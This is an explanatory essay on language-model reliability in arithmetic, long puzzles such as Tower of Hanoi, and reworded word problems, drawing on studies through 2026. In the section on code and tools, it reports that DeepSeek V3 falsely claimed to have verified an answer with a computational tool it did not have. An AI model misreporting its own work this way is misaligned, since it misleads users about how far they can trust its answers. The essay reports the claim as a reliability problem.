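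Transformers can do better than this. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) trained a small transformer only to add whole numbers and verified its entire method. A larger network that had this model built in, and was trained to subtract as well, reused much of the addition circuitry. General language models learn addition from text on all kinds of subjects, and for predicting that text, a method that is nearly always right for short sums may be good enough.

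How the newest models calculate is less clear. Claude Opus 4.8, which relies little on written steps to multiply large numbers, could have learned a more complete procedure or many more rules and finer circles. Its accuracy alone doesn't show which, and none of the studies above looked inside a model that strong.

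## How often models get arithmetic wrong, and why it persisted

A network that estimates a sum and looks up its last digit should do well on short sums and worse on long ones. Researchers measure how much worse by giving models thousands of problems and marking the answers. Scores improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but they also depend on whether the model may write anything before it answers.

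### Multiplication in 2024

The 2024 results are now dated, but they started much of the public argument. Yuntian Deng, whose tests Dziri's essay reported, measured how accurately each model multiplied numbers of different lengths. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped at about four digits and o1's at about nine. In an interview with the University of Waterloo, Deng called this a notable improvement but still a major flaw. He argued that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten digits because the student has grasped the principle, whereas a model trained on nine digits typically can't.

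The comparison is a little generous to the student, who would also make more slips on the longer problem. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. A student who gets each product right 99.8% of the time, and makes no other mistakes, would solve 85% of the nine-digit problems and 82% of the ten-digit ones. A gentle decline is therefore compatible with knowing the method. GPT-4o's trouble at four digits is harder to explain this way, since those problems take only 16 products and the same student would get 97% of them right.

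The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made the complaint more bluntly a year earlier. MathGLM's developers had trained the model on 50 million arithmetic records and announced that it did not need a calculator. Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, replied that 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029, with "no partial credit for coming close". He argued that a 70% success rate is not good enough for multiplication.

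### A hundred sums at every length

Models also get addition wrong, though it ought to be easier than multiplication. *AI-rithmetic*, a February 2026 study by Bie and colleagues at Google, tested six models on 10,000 random sums, 100 for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The marking was lenient, and a reply containing several numbers counted as correct if any one of them was right. Even so, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models were already making a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The decline was also uneven. GPT-5, for example, did better on lengths divisible by three.

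Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance.

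The other kind is a close carry error. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, and a model that fails to carry starts its answer with a 2. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries by mistake starts with a 3. Bie and colleagues looked for these errors at the leftmost wrong digit, since models write from left to right.

Misaligned numbers and misjudged carries together account for 92.4% of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. These figures don't measure how often each model was wrong. Claude mostly misjudged carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. A misaligned sum is often wrong by a factor of about ten or more, which a rough estimate would reveal, but a missed carry in the middle of a 75-digit number leaves an answer that looks correct.

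### Small errors over many columns

Carry errors turn out to follow a simple rule. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting each close carry wrong, whatever happened at the others. It gets one right with probability 1 − p, so it gets all n of them right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a sum with 15 of them is typically about 75 digits long. If p is 1%, the model gets such a sum right 86% of the time. If p is 5%, that falls to 46%. For the model to get 98.5% of these sums right, p would have to be 0.1%.

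Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They chose p for each model to match its overall success rate, then compared where the first carry error occurred with the formula's prediction. The chance of getting exactly i carries right before the first mistake should be p(1 − p)ⁱ, so first mistakes should become gradually rarer from left to right, because fewer attempts get that far without an error. Gemma 3 27B matched the prediction very well. Several other models matched it roughly, but were less likely than predicted to get the last close carry wrong.

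The computer scientist Yann LeCun had used the same formula in 2023 to criticize models that generate text one token at a time. As a general argument, it also assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. That is reasonable for a bare answer, where a wrong digit stays wrong, but less reasonable for a chain of thought. When *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted an arithmetic error in a model's working, Gemini 3 Flash still reached the right answer without pointing out the error, while some other models carried on from the wrong number. A model with an error rate of 5% per carry that caught and fixed nine errors out of ten would have an effective rate of 0.5% and get 93% of the sums with 15 close carries right, instead of 46%.

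### The smallest problem a model gets wrong

An average can hide a mistake on a very easy problem. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, therefore proposes measuring a model's zero-error horizon, the largest size n for which the model solves every problem of size n or smaller. For multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of its two numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 126, so it got all 126 × 126 = 15,876 products in that range right. At the next size up, it made a mistake. Sato found the first failures on three other tasks as well:

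| Task | Horizon | Problem it got wrong | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of ones odd or even? | 4 digits | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Do the brackets balance? | 10 brackets | A string of 11 brackets | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours that keep linked points different | 4 points | 5 points with 4 links | 2 | 3 |

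The bracket problem has an especially short solution, since an odd number of brackets can never balance.

A single wrong answer can set the horizon. A model that solved every other problem up to size 100 would have a horizon of 9 if it missed one problem of size 10. Sato accepts this instability because the measure is meant as a warning for uses where one careless error could be disastrous. The paper's title therefore rests on at least one wrong answer among the 32 strings of five ones and zeros, and the horizon doesn't show how many of the others GPT-5.2 got right. A model can also fail on problems inside its measured horizon when they are worded differently. The horizon of one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, ranged from 26 to 43 across five ways of asking for the same products.

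### From remembered products to rules

Sato also used the measure to test whether models remember products or work them out. Sato gave all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 to each of the seven models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the results below, the fourth column is the correlation between getting a product right and how often that product appears in a large collection of web text. The last column is the share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100.

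| Parameters | Horizon | Accuracy | Correlation with web text | Errors that are multiples of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% | 0.27 | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% | 0.20 | 78% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 86% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 90% |

The smallest model answered 2 to 1 × 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 42 for 1 × 21, which looks like faulty recall, because it got many harder products right. The 32-billion-parameter model first failed at 34 × 29, answering 1,006 instead of 986, a mistake that a person who forgot a carry could make. The larger models also had relatively more trouble with products that require carrying, which shouldn't make a difference if a model only recalls memorised answers. Sato concludes that the models in this family shift from memorisation to rules as they get larger.

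The trend is probably real, but two of these measures overstate it. When a model makes very few errors, its results vary too little for a high correlation. Even if frequency in web text completely determined which products a model missed, the correlation could reach only about 0.21 for the largest model, compared with 0.86 for the smallest. As a share of that maximum, the measured correlation fell from 31% to 18%, a much smaller drop than in the raw figures. The second measure is weak because an answer that is off by a multiple of 10 shows only that the model got the last digit right. Long multiplication gets the last digit right, but so does the shortcut traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combines a remembered last digit with an estimate of the answer's size. The errors therefore show that the larger models use some regularity of arithmetic, but not that they use long multiplication.

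### What the instructions allowed

Bie and colleagues ended each question with "Write just the answer", and Sato's instruction was "Answer with only the integer". For a model that does not reason first, this removes the chain of thought, so the model has to produce the leading digit of a 75-digit sum before writing any working. Models such as GPT-5 can still reason in hidden text before answering, but Bie and colleagues don't report which reasoning setting they used, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 worked through the sums it got wrong or answered at once.

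They did try several other prompts, but none gave significantly better results. They also argue that an intelligent system shouldn't depend much on how someone words a question if the intention is clear. That is fair about wording, but an instruction to write only the answer can also change the method. A person would find 75-digit sums much harder under the same rule.

Sato tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, only on the brackets. In this informal check, on the ChatGPT website in January 2026, the model often still called the unbalanced string balanced. At least one of the failures could therefore persist even when the model reasoned in writing first. The study doesn't establish whether the mistakes on 127 × 82 and 11000 would persist too.

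Counting is a clearer example of an error that persists despite a long chain of thought. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models how many items were in a list. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically generated 1,800 tokens of reasoning per question, yet it miscounted long lists, and 32 of its 47 errors past a certain length were exactly 100 too low. It might answer 197 for a list of 297. When asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right 233 times out of 240. The most natural explanation is that it kept track within each hundred but lost count of the hundreds.

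### Newer models

By mid-2026, the best models could do the multiplications that o1 had got wrong. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, tests models on seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In the first round, in May 2025, no model solved the nine-digit problem. In an update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

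The improvement is clear, though its size is uncertain. In the first round, the answer key for the nine-digit problem was wrong because the programming language JavaScript had rounded it, so the check may have marked correct answers wrong. The older models haven't been retested. Five correct answers to one problem are also weak evidence of reliability, since a model that solved it 55% of the time would have a 5% chance of getting all five right. And 987,654,321 and 123,456,789 are the kind of numbers people like to multiply in print, so their product might have been in a model's training data.

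Open models that write out their steps do well on ordinary sums too. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of eight such models on numbers of one to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every addition problem at least once. The tests also included problems in base 7, where 5 + 4 is written 12. An average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. A person would need a new multiplication table as well as a new rule for carrying (5 × 6 is 42 in base 7), so the result reflects unfamiliar facts as well as a weak procedure. Still, these models had evidently not learned a method of multiplying that they could easily transfer to another base.

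At six digits in base 7, one DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters got 14% of the products right on its first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If every product had been equally hard for it, 32 attempts would have solved about 99%, so some must have been much harder than others. The extra attempts are also of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the newest large test of easy questions. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and models answered each question four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when a group counted only if the model answered every variant correctly all four times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest group score, according to *An AI reliability test scored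 one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

If mistakes were random, as close carry errors nearly are, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers in a group right only 61% of the time. The best models do much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a few groups. Only three of the 136 groups are about arithmetic, and 73% of all wrong answers came from questions about images. The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a trial panel had got it wrong.

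### Why easy errors lasted

Small networks have learned to add and multiply almost without error when researchers trained them for it, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the errors. General models can predict most text with a method that works for short sums, and the independent-error formula shows how such a method can look adequate for years. If a model gets 1% of close carries wrong, it makes a carry error in only about one column in 500, because most columns aren't close, but it still fails one 75-digit sum in seven.

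Benchmarks gave developers little reason to look for such errors. Kelly and colleagues blame the usual scoring method, which checks whether a model can solve a hard problem in one attempt or several, and so hides how often it fails on an easy one. The weakness probably also mattered less because models could use calculators and code.

### Written steps, code and training

Writing out steps breaks a long calculation into smaller ones. In the check by sanand0, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766, which made one part of the multiplication easy. Steps also let a model check its work, though Gemini 3.7 Flash's counting errors show that a model may still miss its mistakes.

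For someone who just needs the right answer, code is the better remedy. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run programs. It usually wrote a short Python script, and it was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. The few remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly. Sato expects the first problem to persist, because a model may skip the calculator for a product that looks easy, such as 127 × 82. A model may also falsely claim to have used a tool. DeepSeek V3, which had no calculator in the check by sanand0, claimed to have confirmed its answer with a "reliable computational tool". Real tools can also be inexact, as the rounded answer key showed.

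Training can fix a particular weakness, but someone has to know about it first. Bie and colleagues doubt that developers can build a reliable general system by correcting faults one at a time as people discover them. The June 2026 scores are some evidence against this view, since models improved greatly at a task that few people would use them for. But companies don't fully disclose their training data, so the improvement could come from better general reasoning or from a lot of practice at multiplication.

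### People need paper too

Few people could add two 75-digit numbers in their heads, and fewer still could do it while writing the answer from left to right. Failing would not show that a person can't reason. On this view, tests that allow only an answer unfairly compare a model that can't write out its steps with a person who can.

The objection is strong for the long sums and for 127 × 82, which many adults would get wrong without paper. It is weaker for 11000, since nobody needs paper to see that it contains two ones. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 Thinking, which had the equivalent of paper, misjudged eleven brackets. People who can't do a sum mentally usually know it, and ask for a pencil or give a rough figure. The models in these studies often gave an exact number instead, with nothing to distinguish wrong numbers from right ones.

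## Carrying out long procedures without losing the thread

People can follow a method through far more steps on paper than in their heads, and a chain of thought gives a reasoning model similar help. To see how far that help goes, researchers keep the method the same, make the problem longer and watch for the point where the model goes wrong. They were already arguing over the results of such tests before o1 existed.

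### Calculations drawn as graphs

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured the size of a problem by drawing its solution as a computation graph. Each point is a value, and arrows lead from each value to the results that depend on it. The graph for 7 × 49 starts from 7, 4 and 9. Arrows from 7 and 9 lead to 63, which splits into the digit to write (3) and the carry (6). Arrows from 7 and 4 lead to 28. The 28 and the carried 6 lead to 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The longest route runs from 9 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343. It has four arrows, so the graph has a depth of four. Longer numbers make the graph both deeper and wider.

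The study tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its scores are out of date. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell to near zero as the problems got larger. The same happened with logic puzzles and with a problem about choosing numbers from a list. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones, even when it was trained on written-out steps.

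To find out why, Dziri and colleagues checked how often each part of a test problem's graph, such as everything leading to the 34 above, had appeared in the training examples. The parts had appeared much more often for problems the model got right. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen, without learning the general method. This is only a correlation, and a model that was learning the method would also do better on the parts it had practised most. A stronger sign comes from four-digit by two-digit products, which the training had not included. When GPT-3 got one of these right, its working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time.

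### Apple's four puzzles

Two years later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked whether reasoning models had escaped this limit. The researchers, who worked at Apple, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
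| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, moving only forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in line with n (11 for n = 3) |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

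To move ten disks in Tower of Hanoi, you move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart V3, and o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero, at about eight disks in Tower of Hanoi.

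The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. The decline was most pronounced in o3-mini.

The researchers also put a solution method in the prompt, expecting that following a method would be much easier than finding one. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. This is striking for Tower of Hanoi, where the method specifies every move, but less so for Checker Jumping, where the method was to try each legal move and back out of dead ends. A model that followed that method perfectly would still have had to search.

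Accuracy falls sharply partly because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the "collapse" doesn't necessarily mean that a model suddenly loses the method. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.3% of its moves right would solve about 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 18% with eight, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

A constant risk of error on each move can't explain all the failures. If it did, the first mistake would come about equally early in any long solution, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. It also almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are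 rare on the web, which is close to what *Faith and Fate* had proposed.

### The replies to Apple

Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models were cutting long answers short. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) In one replication, a model broke off with "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The token limit can't explain the collapse, because a move takes about 10 tokens, so eight disks need about 2,600 and even twelve need only 41,000 of the 64,000 allowed. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stopped before they had to. But stopping early would only leave a list incomplete, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around the 40th of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so with ten.

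Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns ran into trouble at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. Answer length was therefore at most part of the problem.

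Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare asking for one to letting a student use software in an integration exam. A correct program shows that the model can state the method, perhaps only from memory, but not that it can carry out the steps itself, which is what the procedure test measures.

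Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, and point out that most models had already failed at three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Longer solutions therefore did not make this puzzle harder.

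The scoring also drew criticism. One illegal move fails a whole solution, which is fair for a procedure, since a single wrong carry also makes a sum wrong. But Lawsen argues that an automatic checker can't distinguish a model that is unable to solve a puzzle from one that declines to write everything out. The Blocks World prompt also required the fewest possible moves, which is much harder than finding any valid solution, although the checker accepted any valid solution. That instruction may have made the Blocks World scores too low.

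Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher, rejects the findings altogether. He told Quanta Magazine that they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He gave no figures, but said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on GPT-5.5 or a later model. Kambhampati thinks Apple found the models' "inference horizon", a training-dependent limit on how many steps they can follow, and that newer models can follow more. A rerun with much larger puzzles could test the two views. If Kambhampati is right, the models should collapse again at some larger size, whereas Bubeck's view implies that they should keep going as long as the answer fits in their output.

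### Following a plan that someone else supplies

A model can fail at a long task by choosing the wrong steps or by making a mistake in carrying out the right ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the second kind of failure with a task that requires no planning. The model is given a list that pairs common words with numbers between −99 and 99. It then receives one word per turn and has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (17) and "river" (−42), the total goes from 0 to 17 to −25.

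Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have completed 15 turns without a mistake in 86% of runs.

The researchers also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that had to answer without reasoning could handle no more than about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Adding is a fairly forgiving task because a model can group the numbers in any order, while each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the position before it.

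Sinha and colleagues conclude that people should not mistake a failure to carry out a plan for an inability to reason. This is a reasonable reading of the Hanoi results, since the models knew the method. But a pupil who knows how to do long multiplication and can't finish a problem still lacks part of the skill. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

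Small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer procedures. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

Another way to complete longer procedures is to give the model less to keep track of. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy and the current position and asked for a single move, and the system chose each move by a vote. The harness, meaning the software around the model, stored the position and controlled when to call the model again. The result shows that people can build a very reliable system out of unreliable calls. Because the harness tracked the position, the result doesn't show that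 a model can keep its own place for a million steps, so it doesn't weaken Kambhampati's claim.

One move per call worked much less well in Checker Jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models, including GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, a rule that picks a good next move and tested them on puzzles of increasing size. The error rate was close to zero at most positions but above 50% at a few. When the models made mistakes, they had usually chosen the right move but miscopied the board. On its hardest positions, o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row of the same colour, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The models mostly had trouble at different positions, so these steps aren't hard in themselves.

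Voting can't repair a mistake that a model makes most of the time. If a model is right 60% of the time at some position and always makes the same mistake otherwise, a majority vote of 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be wrong about 98% of the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 completed 96% of its runs with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15, although the smaller puzzle takes 33 fewer moves.

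### Recovering from a mistake

*Faith and Fate* includes a proof that long procedures defeat models of this kind, and the proof depends on how often a model recovers. Suppose a model that is on course goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on course with probability c. After many steps, its chance of being right settles at

c / (c + ε).

Dziri and colleagues assumed that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck. That makes c, its chance of recovering at each step, tiny compared with ε, its chance of making a mistake at each step, so the chance of a right answer falls towards zero as the procedure gets longer. A model that checks its work can do far better. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, the chance of a right answer settles at 90%, however long the procedure. The proof is sound, but whether it applies to reasoning models depends on how well they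 correct themselves.

Sinha and colleagues tested models without written reasoning by making some of their earlier totals in a conversation wrong, then measuring how accurately they updated the total at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, probably because models learn to continue text the way it began, mistakes included. Larger models handled long records better, but not faulty ones. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models weren't affected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. Their chains of thought didn't refer to those answers at all, which protected the models from their earlier mistakes but isn't quite the same as finding and fixing them.

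Apple's study is less encouraging about how well models correct themselves within a single chain. On medium-sized puzzles, the models often tried wrong solutions before reaching a right one. On puzzles large enough that their accuracy collapsed, they tended to settle on an early wrong solution and spend the rest of the chain on it.

Predicting the same move from a different starting point can also help. At the hardest position with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and wrote out the moves, and every time when it started two moves earlier. So when the model's single-move answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it predict overlapping sequences of eight moves from different starting points, and pooled the predictions. With this method, GPT-5.2 completed every run with 15 checkers of each colour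 and 80% with 17. The 17-checker puzzle takes 323 moves, and each solution used about 43.5 million tokens.

### Long tasks, half the time

Few jobs consist of hundreds of prescribed moves, and METR's time horizons measure something closer to ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR (2026) puts the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tests were becoming too easy by early 2026 because most of the tasks took people eight hours or less. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks. They found that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

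This doesn't mean that a model can carry out 27 hours' worth of steps without an error. At one move per second, a person would need only 17 minutes for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. A model working on a software task can write a program to do the repetitive parts, run it, read the error messages and try again, all of which makes it more likely to recover from an error. Apple deliberately kept that chance low in its puzzles by ruling out tools.

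The number of hours is also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. o1-preview's 20-minute horizon falls within the range where difficulty hardly rises.

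The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

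A 50% success rate can describe two different kinds of model. One completes the same half of the tasks every time and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance at every task. Both have the same horizon, but extra attempts help only the second.

Time horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the best models of November 2026 had the same ratio, their 27-hour horizon at 50% would fall to about 5 hours at 80%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve drawn through GPT-5's two figures reaches 99% success at tasks of about half a minute, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

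## The same problem in different words, for models and for people

A longer puzzle gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but changing a name in a word problem, or the number of kiwis from 44 to 52, adds no steps. A method that solves the original should therefore solve the new version. Since 2024, researchers have used such changes to argue that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. But psychologists have plenty of evidence that wording also causes mistakes in people who can reason, which the argument assumes doesn't happen.

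### New names, new numbers and five small kiwis

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. The researchers, most of them at Apple, gave these 50 versions of the test to 25 models, with eight worked examples before each question.

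They also made some questions harder by adding conditions. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a price cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 lowers it to $18.

The most famous change to a problem adds a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and the small open model Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

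| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered most models' scores more than changing the names did, but the o1 models handled both changes well. o1-preview scored slightly higher with two extra clauses than with none, which is hard to explain if it only followed familiar templates. The irrelevant clause still lowered its score by 15 points. In one question, Liam wants to know what his school supplies cost now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview calculated last year's prices and answered $261.90.

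Mirzadeh and colleagues then showed models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and without the distracting clause. This made almost no difference for several models, though some weaker ones improved a lot. The researchers concluded that the models reproduce steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

### Contamination, surface cues and noise

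A lower score after a change of wording can have several causes, and only some of them tell against reasoning.

| Explanation | How it lowers the score | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model learned the original questions in training | A large drop on published questions and little or none on unpublished ones |
| Surface cues | The model links a word such as "smaller" with an operation such as subtraction | Errors in a particular direction, on old and new questions alike |
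| Noise | The original score was lucky, or the model slips at random | Scores that rise about as often as they fall, and differences that shrink in larger tests |

Noise explains more of the GSM-Symbolic results than the headlines suggested. o1-preview scored 96% on the original questions and averaged 92.7% on the new ones. If it has a 92.7% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will typically vary by √(0.927 × 0.073 / 100), or 2.6 percentage points, so luck could easily account for the 3.3-point gap. Gemma2-9B's drop of 7.9 points is about twice its typical variation, which makes it a borderline case.

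Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this kind of objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), which uses GSM-Symbolic as a case study in analysing test scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact. They accept that their results aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. A pupil who knows grade-school mathematics but no high-school mathematics will score 50% on a test with ten questions of each kind, and will get the same ten right every time, so the pupil's answers aren't random like coin tosses. In their view, a true reasoner who can solve a problem about Oliver can solve it about Sophie, so any variation at all is a bad sign.

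That is a reasonable standard for consistency, but inconsistency isn't evidence that a model memorised the original test. A model that had never seen GSM8K could also make occasional mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people do too, although they believe this happens very rarely on questions this easy.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount when the names and numbers changed. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant when the worked examples used a different layout, or when the model had to write its solution as a Python function. The paper also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, and allowing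 for this removed half of the remaining significant effects.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and dismissed larger numbers as an explanation. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference adds up over several steps. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would explain more than a quarter of Gemma2-9B's drop.

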